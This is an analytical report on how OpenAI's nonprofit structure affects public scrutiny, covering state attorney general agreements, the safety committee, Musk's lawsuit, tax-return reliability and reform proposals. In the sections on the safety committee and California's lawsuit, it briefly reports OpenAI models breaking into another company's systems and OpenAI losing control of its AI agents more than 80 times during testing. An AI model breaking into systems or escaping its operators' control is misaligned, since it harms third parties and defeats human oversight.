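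SpaceX shareholders who think a deal was unfair may find it hard to sue. The company is a Texas corporation, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% for anyone who sues on the company's behalf. At a company worth more than $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be over $30 billion of stock.

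### The four groups compared

| | OpenAI | Mozilla | Anthropic | xAI (SpaceX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The charity appoints the company's directors | The charity's board | The trust elects most directors; the founders have 50.1% of other votes | Elon Musk |
| Who receives the profits | Shareholders, including the charity | The charity | Holders of Class A and Class N shares | SpaceX's shareholders |
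| Main public documents | The charity's Form 990; restructuring agreements; some foreign accounts | Form 990; audited group accounts; bylaws | Securities filings, including the trust agreement; yearly benefit report | Securities filings |
| Who can enforce the purpose | Attorneys general, the IRS and, for the PBC, large shareholders | California's attorney general and the IRS | Shareholders above a minimum stake | Nobody, since xAI gave up its public purpose |

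Outsiders can now learn the most about Anthropic, especially who holds which votes, what it owes its suppliers and whether it makes money. Mozilla is better documented on how a charity earns money from its companies, with a record going back many years and public bylaws. SpaceX's filings are most useful on deals between a company and its insiders.

OpenAI's lack of published accounts seems to result from being private, although Mozilla's companies are also private and their results are published every year. Anthropic and xAI also published no accounts until they or their owner wanted to sell shares. Before 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit disclosed more than those two rivals did, including its directors' pay and the name of every large grant recipient. It could also publish its bylaws, its conflict of interest policy and the valuation behind its 26% stake without waiting for a stock market listing.

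## What attorneys general and courts can examine

OpenAI has not published its charity's bylaws or the valuation behind the charity's 26% stake, but a state attorney general can demand such papers in an investigation, and a judge can order a company to give its emails to someone who is suing it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for more than a year and announced the terms they had secured, but published little of what they had read. Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, but it put hundreds of pieces of evidence and several directors' testimony on the public record.

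### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Shareholders can sue a company's directors for wasting its money. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to help are usually too numerous to go to court together, so state law gives the attorney general the job of holding its directors to account. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

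California's attorney general is primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets and making sure charities follow their articles of incorporation. This responsibility extends to charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. An attorney general who finds a breach can ask a court to remove directors, undo a deal or make insiders repay the charity.

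OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, so both states can act, but it is less clear whose law applies. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts normally judge a corporation's dealings with its own directors by the law of the state where it is incorporated. The petitioners who asked California to step in argued that the doctrine didn't apply here, and OpenAI (2025) left the question aside in its reply. The later agreement with California avoids most of the problem, since California supervises the charity's assets and Delaware law defines its directors' duties.

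California's nonprofit law also lets a charity's directors, officers and members sue over a breach of charitable trust. At OpenAI the members are the directors, so this doesn't let any outsider sue. Most other people need the attorney general's permission to sue on the public's behalf, as a "relator". A donor who kept no rights over a gift usually can't sue, because the money belongs to the charity. These limits protect charities from repeated lawsuits, but if the attorney general does nothing, probably no outsider can sue.

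The IRS can tax insiders who take too much from a charity and revoke the charity's tax exemption, but it can't dismiss a director or reverse a sale. Its audits are confidential, so if it examined OpenAI's 2019 transfer and found nothing wrong, the public might never know.

Attorneys general in other states can still enforce consumer law. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that a coalition of 42 is investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. The investigation concerns how OpenAI treats its users, not what happened to the charity's property.

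### Notice before a large transfer

A California charity must notify the attorney general at least 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the deal is part of its regular activities or the attorney general waives the notice. The deal doesn't need the attorney general's approval. The notice is meant to allow time to object, since a court can stop a sale much more easily than reverse it.

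The rule is written for charities incorporated in California, so it may not bind OpenAI's nonprofit. If it applied in 2019, OpenAI had to give notice before moving its research into the partnership, but only if the research made up substantially all of the nonprofit's assets. Whether it did depends on what the research was worth, which OpenAI has never disclosed. The only report to the attorney general that OpenAI has cited came about 20 months after it announced the partnership.

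In 2025 OpenAI notified California of the recapitalization on October 10 and 13, and closed the deal on October 28. That was slightly less than 20 days' notice, but it hardly mattered, because the attorney general's office had been investigating the plans for about a year and a half.

### The restructuring agreements

OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company. OpenAI then revised the plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta said the final concessions ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose.

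California's memorandum and Delaware's statement of no objection have nearly the same terms, judging by Not For Private Gain's comparison. These are the main ones in California's version:

- **Directors.** As long as the charity holds the company's Class N stock, it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- **Major changes.** The company needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N stock or, with an exception for acquisitions, create other stock that can vote on directors.
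- **Safety and security.** On these issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- **Support.** The company must give the charity the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides.
- **Notice.** The charity must tell Bonta's office 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.
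- **Reporting.** The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a committee of the charity's board twice a year.

The agreement gives the charity the exclusive power to appoint directors, but not the exclusive power to remove them. If shareholders removed a director, only the charity could choose the replacement, so shareholders could disrupt the board but not take it over. A bigger weakness is that the charity's board, most of whose members also direct the company, may give up the Class N stock. The agreement doesn't give the attorney general a veto over that decision, so an attorney general who objected would have 21 days to go to court or persuade the board to keep the stock.

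The safety rule also depends on what counts as a safety issue, and OpenAI has not published its definition. Suppose the company could release a model in March or test it for another month. The directors are allowed to consider the revenue they would lose by waiting only if they treat this as a product decision rather than a safety decision.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the deal on the basis that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity. He also relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers, and his promise holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts. Delaware had Moelis analyze the transaction, but Attorney General Kathy Jennings gave no valuation when she announced the result.

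The agreement concerned the charity's control over its affiliates, but Renny Hwang, who signed it for the charity, was deputy general counsel of one of those affiliates, OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

### Unpublished contracts and consents

The memorandum is public, but several of its terms depend on other documents.

| Subject | Document with the details | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Class N powers and the mission-only rule | The company's certificate of incorporation | Yes, through Delaware's company register |
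| Powers of the safety committee | A written consent of the charity's board, September 15, 2024 | Only a short quotation |
| The committee's right to approve company actions | A contract between the charity and the company | No, but OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy |
| Staff and services for the charity | A Support and Services Agreement | No |
| Fairness of the price | Papers given to the attorneys general | No |

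A member of the public could request the approval contract from Bonta's office under California's public records law, but the office can often withhold records from its investigations. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not reply when the outlet asked what would protect the charity's independence.

### The safety committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September the board gave it stronger powers. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair.

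Under the restructuring agreements, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the charity and can stop the release of a model, even one that the company's risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and the company must give him everything its directors regularly receive.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the charity's control of the company "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on it. Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit the next year is some evidence against this. He said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He also said nobody at the company had pushed back.

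Two formal delays show that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But outsiders don't know which models it delayed, how long the delays lasted or what worried the members. The committee has been able to delay models since September 2024, so the delays may predate the agreements. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the public could not tell whether anyone had warned the committee about earlier signs of trouble.

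### Compliance after one year

The charity's and the company's boards still overlap almost completely. OpenAI says the overlap is deliberate and meant to avoid "fragmented governance". In early September 2026, nine of the charity's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run Nubank and BNY, financial firms that are OpenAI customers.

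The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who would serve only on the charity's board. The OpenAI Foundation named Paul Christiano on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, and also put him on the safety committee. His appointment satisfies Delaware's agreement, which asked only for at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board. It may not satisfy California's, which refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI had said that an existing director would make the switch. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh review by an advocacy coalition, accepts that the appointment met the minimum.

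Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member with technical expertise in AI safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't yet judge his committee that way.

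Staffing is harder to assess. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the charity had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The charity made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at trial whether the charity employed safety researchers. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company "ensures safety".

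The coalition rates this commitment "potentially noncompliant". That seems fair, though company employees could be helping the committee without any announcement, in which case the committee would be relying on people whose work it is supposed to check. Under the agreement, the charity's board makes the final decision on the support it needs, so if the committee lacks staff, the board has either not asked for them or not insisted.

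The annual report was the public's best chance to learn about all this. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026 and does not appear to have published one by early December, more than 13 months after the recapitalization. OpenAI might argue that it isn't late, since the agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first. There is also no public information about the required meetings with attorneys general, and no public confirmation that the company has set up its audit, pay and nominating committees.

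### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

Only the parties can enforce the memorandum, and disputes go to a state court in San Francisco. Bonta's office has since sued OpenAI, but under different laws. It served an investigative subpoena on September 29, 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and Bonta announced the lawsuit on November 16 (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

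The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the charity and the company as defendants. It relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than charity law. The state may have chosen these laws because it can win under them without showing that any director breached a duty to the charity. The case is therefore less likely to reveal whether the safety committee did its job. If a court fines the charity, the money will come out of charitable assets.

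The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, even an office that can legally demand documents and regularly meets with OpenAI's managers has struggled to get them. No court has ruled on the accusation. The complaint did make public that OpenAI had told the office it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

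### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued as a donor, normally a weak position. He argued that he had given OpenAI money for a particular charitable purpose and that OpenAI had accepted it on those terms. If so, the money was in a charitable trust, and someone who creates one can have a better claim to enforce it than someone who simply makes a gift. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit that worked for the good of humanity. He wanted the court to remove Altman, among other changes.

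OpenAI dismissed the case as sour grapes and an attempt to help Musk's own AI company, xAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI also argued that he had sued too late. A rival's motives don't make his claims false, but they show why courts are wary of letting private people enforce a charity's purpose. Musk could choose which remedies to seek, and weakening OpenAI would have helped xAI whether or not it helped the charity.

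The three-week trial produced far more public information than the restructuring agreements have so far. Lawyers showed the jury emails, diary entries and text messages. Much of what outsiders know about Microsoft's profit caps, Brockman's $30 billion stake and the safety committee's delays comes from the case. Witnesses, including former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's honesty that arose before the board dismissed him in 2023.

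The case also drew attention to directors' outside investments. Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The coalition also points to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring agreements. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a director, held Cerebras equity. The coalition calls this self-dealing, but whether the contract was unfair depends on its terms and on whether the three stepped aside from the decision. Contracts like this don't appear on the charity's tax return.

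After the trial, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. The coalition also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI lists its shares, according to the Economic Security Project. Withholding details could have legal consequences because of the condition on Bonta's promise not to object. The contract came after his review, but the directors' stakes or early talks with Cerebras could have been relevant to it.

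On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline to sue. He had filed the federal case in August 2024, more than five years after OpenAI announced its partnership. The jury did not decide whether the 2019 transfer was lawful, whether the nonprofit received a fair price or whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise.

Deadlines like this usually run from when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the harm. The verdict therefore gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it had acted openly, at least toward Musk, though a charity can be open about a deal and still make a bad one.

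Musk said he would appeal, but even if he won, the appeals court would probably order further proceedings rather than rule on the transfers itself. California's attorney general can generally sue to recover charitable property for up to ten years after a breach, which for the 2019 transfer means until 2029. Musk ignored this power when he complained that the judge had given people "a free license to loot charities" if they kept it quiet for a few years. The restructuring agreement doesn't prevent such a suit, because it covers only the recapitalization and Bonta reserved all his other rights.

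## Does the structure limit outside scrutiny?

Critics say OpenAI's structure hides what happens to charitable assets. Defenders say it is a normal corporate group under unusually close supervision. The critics' argument runs like this:

1. Most of the group's decisions and value are in the affiliates.
2. Most of the duties to report publicly fall on the nonprofit parent.
3. What the parent reports is late, incomplete or seldom checked.
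4. The authorities that can look further lack resources or don't publish what they find.
5. Outsiders therefore can't verify that charitable assets serve the charity's purpose.

The conclusion depends on all four preceding claims. For example, if the affiliates published full accounts, it would hardly matter how late the charity filed its tax return.

### Who decides and who reports

OpenAI's affiliates train the models, sign the customers and employ nearly everyone, but only the charity has to file a public return. The charity has some control over the company, because it appoints the company's directors and its safety committee has formally delayed releases twice. But most of the charity's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people make the decisions for both.

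The claim that the structure hides the group's value is weaker than it used to be. The charity's 2024 return showed almost none of that value, but its next return showed $167 billion. The rest of the company belongs to investors and employees, who don't have to account to the public for their own shares. But the public still can't see how the company earns or loses money, which affects what the charity's shares are worth.

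A listed company publishes its audited accounts but not its tax return, and a nonprofit does the reverse, as *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* points out. Neither kind of disclosure extends to a private company beneath a charity. The public therefore gets a tax return for OpenAI's charity, which does little of the group's work, but no accounts or tax returns for the companies that do most of it. The exceptions, such as the Irish and British accounts and the safety reports that California requires, cover small parts of the business.

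A stock market listing would reverse this for OpenAI, because the company would then report every quarter and the charity once a year. The critics' concern would still apply to any AI charity whose company stayed private.

### How accurate charity tax returns are

OpenAI's returns come late, since the charity usually files them about ten and a half months after the year ends. Researchers have studied for decades whether such returns are accurate, because so much work on nonprofits relies on Form 990.

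*Form 990 Data Quality and Reliability* (2026), a research note in the journal *Nonprofit and Voluntary Sector Quarterly*, raises concerns about Form 990 data because they are unaudited and follow tax rules instead of standard accounting principles.

The error counts are fairly reassuring. Nonprofit Quarterly reports an average of 0.77 errors per Form 990 and 0.38 on the shorter Form 990-EZ. Only about 20% of returns had two or more errors, and many errors were harmless omissions, such as failing to copy a figure onto a second line. Researchers who compared returns with audited statements found the returns reliable for basic income and balance sheet entries. The returns are less reliable on items that call for judgment. Charities tend to report less lobbying to the federal government than to the states, and some that raise money from the public report no fundraising costs.

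These findings don't settle much about OpenAI, because comparing a return with a charity's books can't reveal a problem that is also in the books. The cash balance OpenAI's nonprofit reported for 2024 is probably right to the dollar, but the nonprofit put no value on its claim to profits above the caps, apparently in line with ordinary accounting. Its return could therefore match its books perfectly and still leave out its main asset.

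OpenAI left the ownership percentages on Schedule R blank. That omission would be harmless only if readers could find the figures elsewhere, and the rest of the return did not include them.

### How often the IRS checks them

The IRS examined 889 Forms 990, 990-EZ and 990-N in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. Exempt organizations filed about 1.5 million information returns that year, according to *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), a report by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS. That is roughly one examination for every 1,700 returns.

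IRS examinations of tax-exempt organizations rose by a third in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), but they had fallen in seven of the previous eight years. The firm's percentages imply about 2,700 examinations in fiscal 2016 and 670 in fiscal 2024, so even after the increase the IRS was doing about a third as many as in fiscal 2016.

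TIGTA gives these figures for the IRS division that covers exempt organizations:

| | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance checks (whole division, including retirement plans) | 13,349 | 4,622 |
| Exemptions revoked after an examination | 94 | 44 |
| Exemptions lost automatically for not filing | 35,868 | 56,932 |
| Staff overseeing exempt organizations | 550 | 868 |
| Budget for overseeing exempt organizations | $72.0 million | $117.5 million |

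A compliance check is a lighter review of whether an organization reported particular items properly. The division has left its unfinished checks to four employees.

The staff figures overstate staffing because they include people who had already agreed to leave but were still on the payroll. The division as a whole lost 723 employees, about 32% of its workforce, and probably now has fewer people than in 2021. TIGTA did not test the accuracy of the IRS's data.

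The average rate probably understates OpenAI's chances of being examined, because many filers are tiny and the IRS uses data and referrals to pick high-risk cases. A $167 billion charity that has just exchanged its main asset is an obvious candidate. But any examination would be confidential, and because the examiners would be looking for breaches of tax law, finding none wouldn't show that the charity had made a good deal.

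Groups outside the IRS, such as Candid and Charity Navigator, publish and analyze the returns for donors. They told the IRS in Aspen Institute's *IRS Comments 2025 Form 990 Series* (2025) that this work helps keep charities compliant. Outside readers can see that a column is blank, but they can't make OpenAI fill it in.

### What regulators know and what they publish

The complaint that regulators lack resources applies more to the IRS than to the states. Delaware hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to review OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain notes that the restructuring agreements also let the attorney general retain experts at the nonprofit's expense. But a well-funded regulator may still not get the documents it requests. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with blog posts and redacted messages.

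The attorneys general saw confidential material and let OpenAI's deal go ahead, which its defenders can fairly say is how charity law is supposed to work. But outsiders mostly have to trust that the attorneys general asked the right questions. Bank examiners also keep their findings secret, and few people conclude from this that banks are unaccountable, but banks also publish regular accounts that outsiders can use to judge them.

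Critics can also face legal costs. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including the San Francisco Foundation, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). It asked for their internal communications and information about any links to Musk. A company in a lawsuit may seek relevant evidence, and OpenAI could have done this under any corporate structure. But a small nonprofit might now hesitate to criticize it.

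### How much outsiders could verify

The restructuring agreements offer a rough test of the critics' conclusion. They contain 20 commitments, and in early September 2026 Not For Private Gain tried to judge whether OpenAI was keeping each one. The coalition rated five "compliant". It rated another eight "presumed compliant", typically because it knew of nothing to the contrary. The other seven were doubtful, only partly met or not yet due.

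A group of specialist lawyers and advocates, working from public information, could confirm five items, a quarter of the list. They could confirm one of these, the safety committee's power to stop a release, only because Zico Kolter had testified about it at Musk's trial. Some of the others are easy to check, such as whether OpenAI still has its headquarters in California.

This count supports a weaker conclusion than the one critics draw. Outsiders can verify some things, including the size of the charity's stake and the names of its larger US grant recipients, but not that the charity got a fair price in 2019 or 2025, or that it has the staff to supervise the company. This doesn't show that OpenAI has misused anything, and the eight presumptions could all be correct.

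### The case that this is ordinary

Large hospital systems and universities also have many related organizations, including clinics, insurers and research companies. Many teaching hospitals list more of them on Schedule R than OpenAI, which lists 13, so a long list is not evidence of concealment.

Hospitals face a check that OpenAI doesn't. A 2010 law requires the IRS to review the community benefits of every charitable hospital at least once every three years. The IRS completed 916 reviews in fiscal 2025, according to TIGTA. The reviews are not very thorough. IRS agents work from tax returns and public sources without contacting the hospital. In fiscal 2023 the IRS cut the review survey from 207 questions to 17, and that year it referred no hospitals for examination, compared with 73 two years earlier. TIGTA also found that the IRS had missed 142 hospitals it should have reviewed. A similar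 law for AI charities would require the IRS to review them regularly, but those reviews might not be thorough either.

The holding companies protect the charity from its affiliates' debts and keep business income from counting as the charity's own. Those are good reasons for the layers to exist, and probably sufficient ones, but they don't explain why OpenAI stopped disclosing the amounts of its dealings with affiliates in 2024, or why it no longer offers the public its bylaws.

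Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold some information than other information. A rival could profit from OpenAI's model weights, training methods or chip prices, but it is much harder to see how it could use the charity's conflict of interest policy or a 2019 appraisal of research that predates GPT-3. Companies can also redact the sensitive parts of a contract and publish the rest, as Anthropic did with the exhibits to its prospectus.

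Sam Altman defended the recapitalization partly on the ground that it made OpenAI easier to understand. He wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", as quoted by Crouse (2025) in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. He was right about the finances. A 26% stake is far easier to value than a claim on whatever is left after several sets of caps, and the charity's tax return now gives a figure for it. But control of OpenAI is still complicated, because it depends on a special class of stock and on an unpublished contract with the safety committee.

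The best reply to the claim that the structure limits scrutiny is that an ordinary private company would disclose less. Anthropic and xAI disclosed less until they or their owner wanted to sell shares. Someone who thinks of OpenAI mainly as an AI company can reasonably see its tax returns as extra disclosure.

But the law permanently dedicates the charity's share of the group to a public purpose, and donors took tax deductions for some of the money behind it. Other charities are the better comparison for that share, and Mozilla's charity publishes audited accounts for its whole group. The disclosure standard for private companies seems fair for the shares that belong to investors and employees. Both kinds of owner hold shares in the same business, though, so OpenAI can't explain what the charity's share is worth without disclosing a lot about everyone else's.

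### Design or side effect

Opacity is by design if someone chose an arrangement to keep information from the public, and a side effect if they chose it for other reasons. The difference affects which remedies are likely to work. A group that never meant to hide anything might disclose the missing information if asked, but one that did would look for a way around each new rule.

Internal papers from the time would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI designed the structure to limit disclosure. If a tax adviser had told OpenAI that one more LLC would keep a payment off Schedule R, and OpenAI had then created the LLC, that would nearly prove that it did. A memo that discussed lawsuits and taxes but not disclosure would suggest that it did not.

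Without such papers, one can look for choices that reduced disclosure and brought no other obvious benefit. Ending public access to the bylaws, for example, saved no tax and shielded no assets. But even this could be innocent, because lawyers often advise clients to publish nothing they don't have to. Knowing when OpenAI made the decision would help. It told Wired that its practice dated from 2022. Board minutes from that year would support that account, whereas a decision made just after the board crisis of November 2023 would look more like an attempt to avoid questions.

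Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not trying to hide its corporate layers. While the capped-profit structure was still in place, OpenAI published a chart of it, which Crouse describes. The chart showed that a holding company combined the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and that this company owned most of OpenAI Global. Nobody could have learned that from Schedule R.

The layers therefore look like a side effect, but OpenAI seems to have chosen not to disclose the valuations and bylaws. Caution could explain that choice as well as concealment could. The full 2025 return should offer more evidence. If OpenAI Group now counts as a controlled entity, the charity has to report amounts for its larger transactions with it. Reporting only those amounts would be ordinary compliance, but reporting the optional ones too would make it harder to believe that OpenAI set out to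 hide them.

### What each remedy would reveal and cost

Consolidated public accounts would show the group's revenue, losses and debts. OpenAI already prepares audited accounts, so the main drawback would be letting competitors and suppliers see how much it earns and spends. It would have to reveal most of this in a prospectus anyway if it went public.

Consolidated accounts alone wouldn't show payments between the charity and the company, because those payments cancel out. A consolidating schedule would show them by giving each company its own column and marking the entries that cancel out. California could require such accounts from more charities by basing its audit rule on assets as well as revenue.

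**Complete Schedule R entries** would take even less work. OpenAI's accountants presumably know what percentage of each affiliate the charity owns and how much the charity paid for services. The IRS could also require charities to report dollar amounts for transactions with every related organization, not just controlled entities. That would burden a hospital with a hundred affiliates, so a size threshold makes sense. The threshold would have to use market value, because OpenAI's nonprofit looked tiny by book value until 2025. The schedule would still leave out deals between two affiliates.

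Publishing the transfer agreements and valuations would do the most to settle whether the charity got a fair price. The 2019 papers would show what the charity gave up and how the valuer priced an early research lab. The 2025 papers would show the total size of the caps and how likely OpenAI's advisers thought enormous profits were. Those forecasts could be commercially sensitive, and a company about to list its shares has legal reasons to be careful with them. Delaying publication by a few years would address most of these concerns. The 2019 papers are already old enough to publish, though they might help someone challenge the transfer.

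**Separate counsel and staff for the nonprofit** would give the charity people who could read the confidential documents and whose careers didn't depend on the company, though this wouldn't directly tell the public anything. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose whether the charity's board has its own lawyers and to give specific numbers for the support it receives. The coalition says that under the current agreements, the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel train directors in how to handle their duties to both boards. A $5 million annual budget for independent staff would be about 0.003% of the charity's holdings. The main drawback is that independent staff would sometimes slow the company down.

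The foundations created through California's health insurance conversions in the 1990s had boards separate from the companies that had produced their wealth. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls a drug company, as OpenAI's charity controls an AI company, but critics quoted by the Chronicle of Philanthropy say its board is fully independent. So a charity can apparently control a large company without sharing most of its directors with it.

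**Prompt notice of large transfers** would shorten the disclosure delay. A deal made in January can take 22 months to appear on a tax return, whereas a listed US company normally has four business days to announce a major agreement. California's agreement requires 21 days' notice of some changes, but only to the attorney general. A public notice after signing would be cheap and wouldn't reveal the deal to bidders early. Any threshold should apply to the total of related transfers, or a charity could avoid it by splitting a large transfer into smaller ones.

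Private foundation rules would require the charity to report the market value of its assets each year and name its donors publicly. But the rules' ownership limits would also force it to give up control of OpenAI, a major sacrifice for better disclosure. The charity might not face more checks, either. The IRS reports that it examined only 77 returns in fiscal 2025 in the category that includes private foundations. Congress could instead require large public charities to report the market value of what they own, without changing the ownership limits.

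The easiest disclosures to start with are the missing Schedule R entries and the 2019 valuation. OpenAI could publish both without a new law and without revealing how it builds its models.

### Bills and ballot measures

California's lawmakers and campaigners have mostly tried to stop or supervise transfers instead of requiring charities to disclose them. In March 2025 Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced AB 501, described in Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025). The bill would have stopped "startup venture capital nonprofits" from becoming businesses or selling assets with a cumulative market value above $100 million. It applied to those with combined revenue of at least $100 million in any five-year period, a test OpenAI's nonprofit would have met because of its early donations.

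AB 501 lasted less than two weeks in that form. On April 3, Papan replaced the entire text with provisions about liens on aircraft without announcing the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI's For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). The bill became law on September 27, 2026, but as a measure on lawsuits and liens, according to CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026).

Campaigners then tried to go directly to voters. Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI and died in November 2024, filed a ballot initiative with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (Ballotpedia, 2025). It would have created a seven-member state board to oversee certain research charities. The original version covered those whose assets had a fair market value above $1 billion, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations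 Initiative (2026)*. Using market value would have avoided the book value problem.

An amended version focused on research nonprofits that had converted or had moved charitable assets into a business, and also covered those businesses. According to the official summary, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), the board could have defined their continuing charitable obligations, and charities that controlled such businesses would have had to appoint independent directors. This would have addressed the critics' main complaint by putting the parent and its affiliates under one regulator, but it would also have given political appointees a lot of power to interpret a private research organization's mission.

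The initiative needed 546,651 signatures to reach the ballot, and the California Secretary of State recorded it as failed on August 14, 2026. Johnson (2026) reported that another California proposal that year included a commission that could revoke nonprofit conversions. That might have let the state undo a deal like OpenAI's, which would create uncertainty for investors who had already paid for their shares.

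The Treasury announced on April 23, 2026 that the IRS planned to revise Form 990. The changes would cover government grants and contracts, as well as fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity handles money for a project that has no tax exemption of its own (Leahy, 2026, *Treasury Announces IRS Plans to Revise Form 990*). When the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies wrote about the plan, the IRS had not yet proposed any wording or asked for public comments. The announced topics don't include a charity's dealings with its own affiliates, but critics could use the comment period to ask the IRS to include them.
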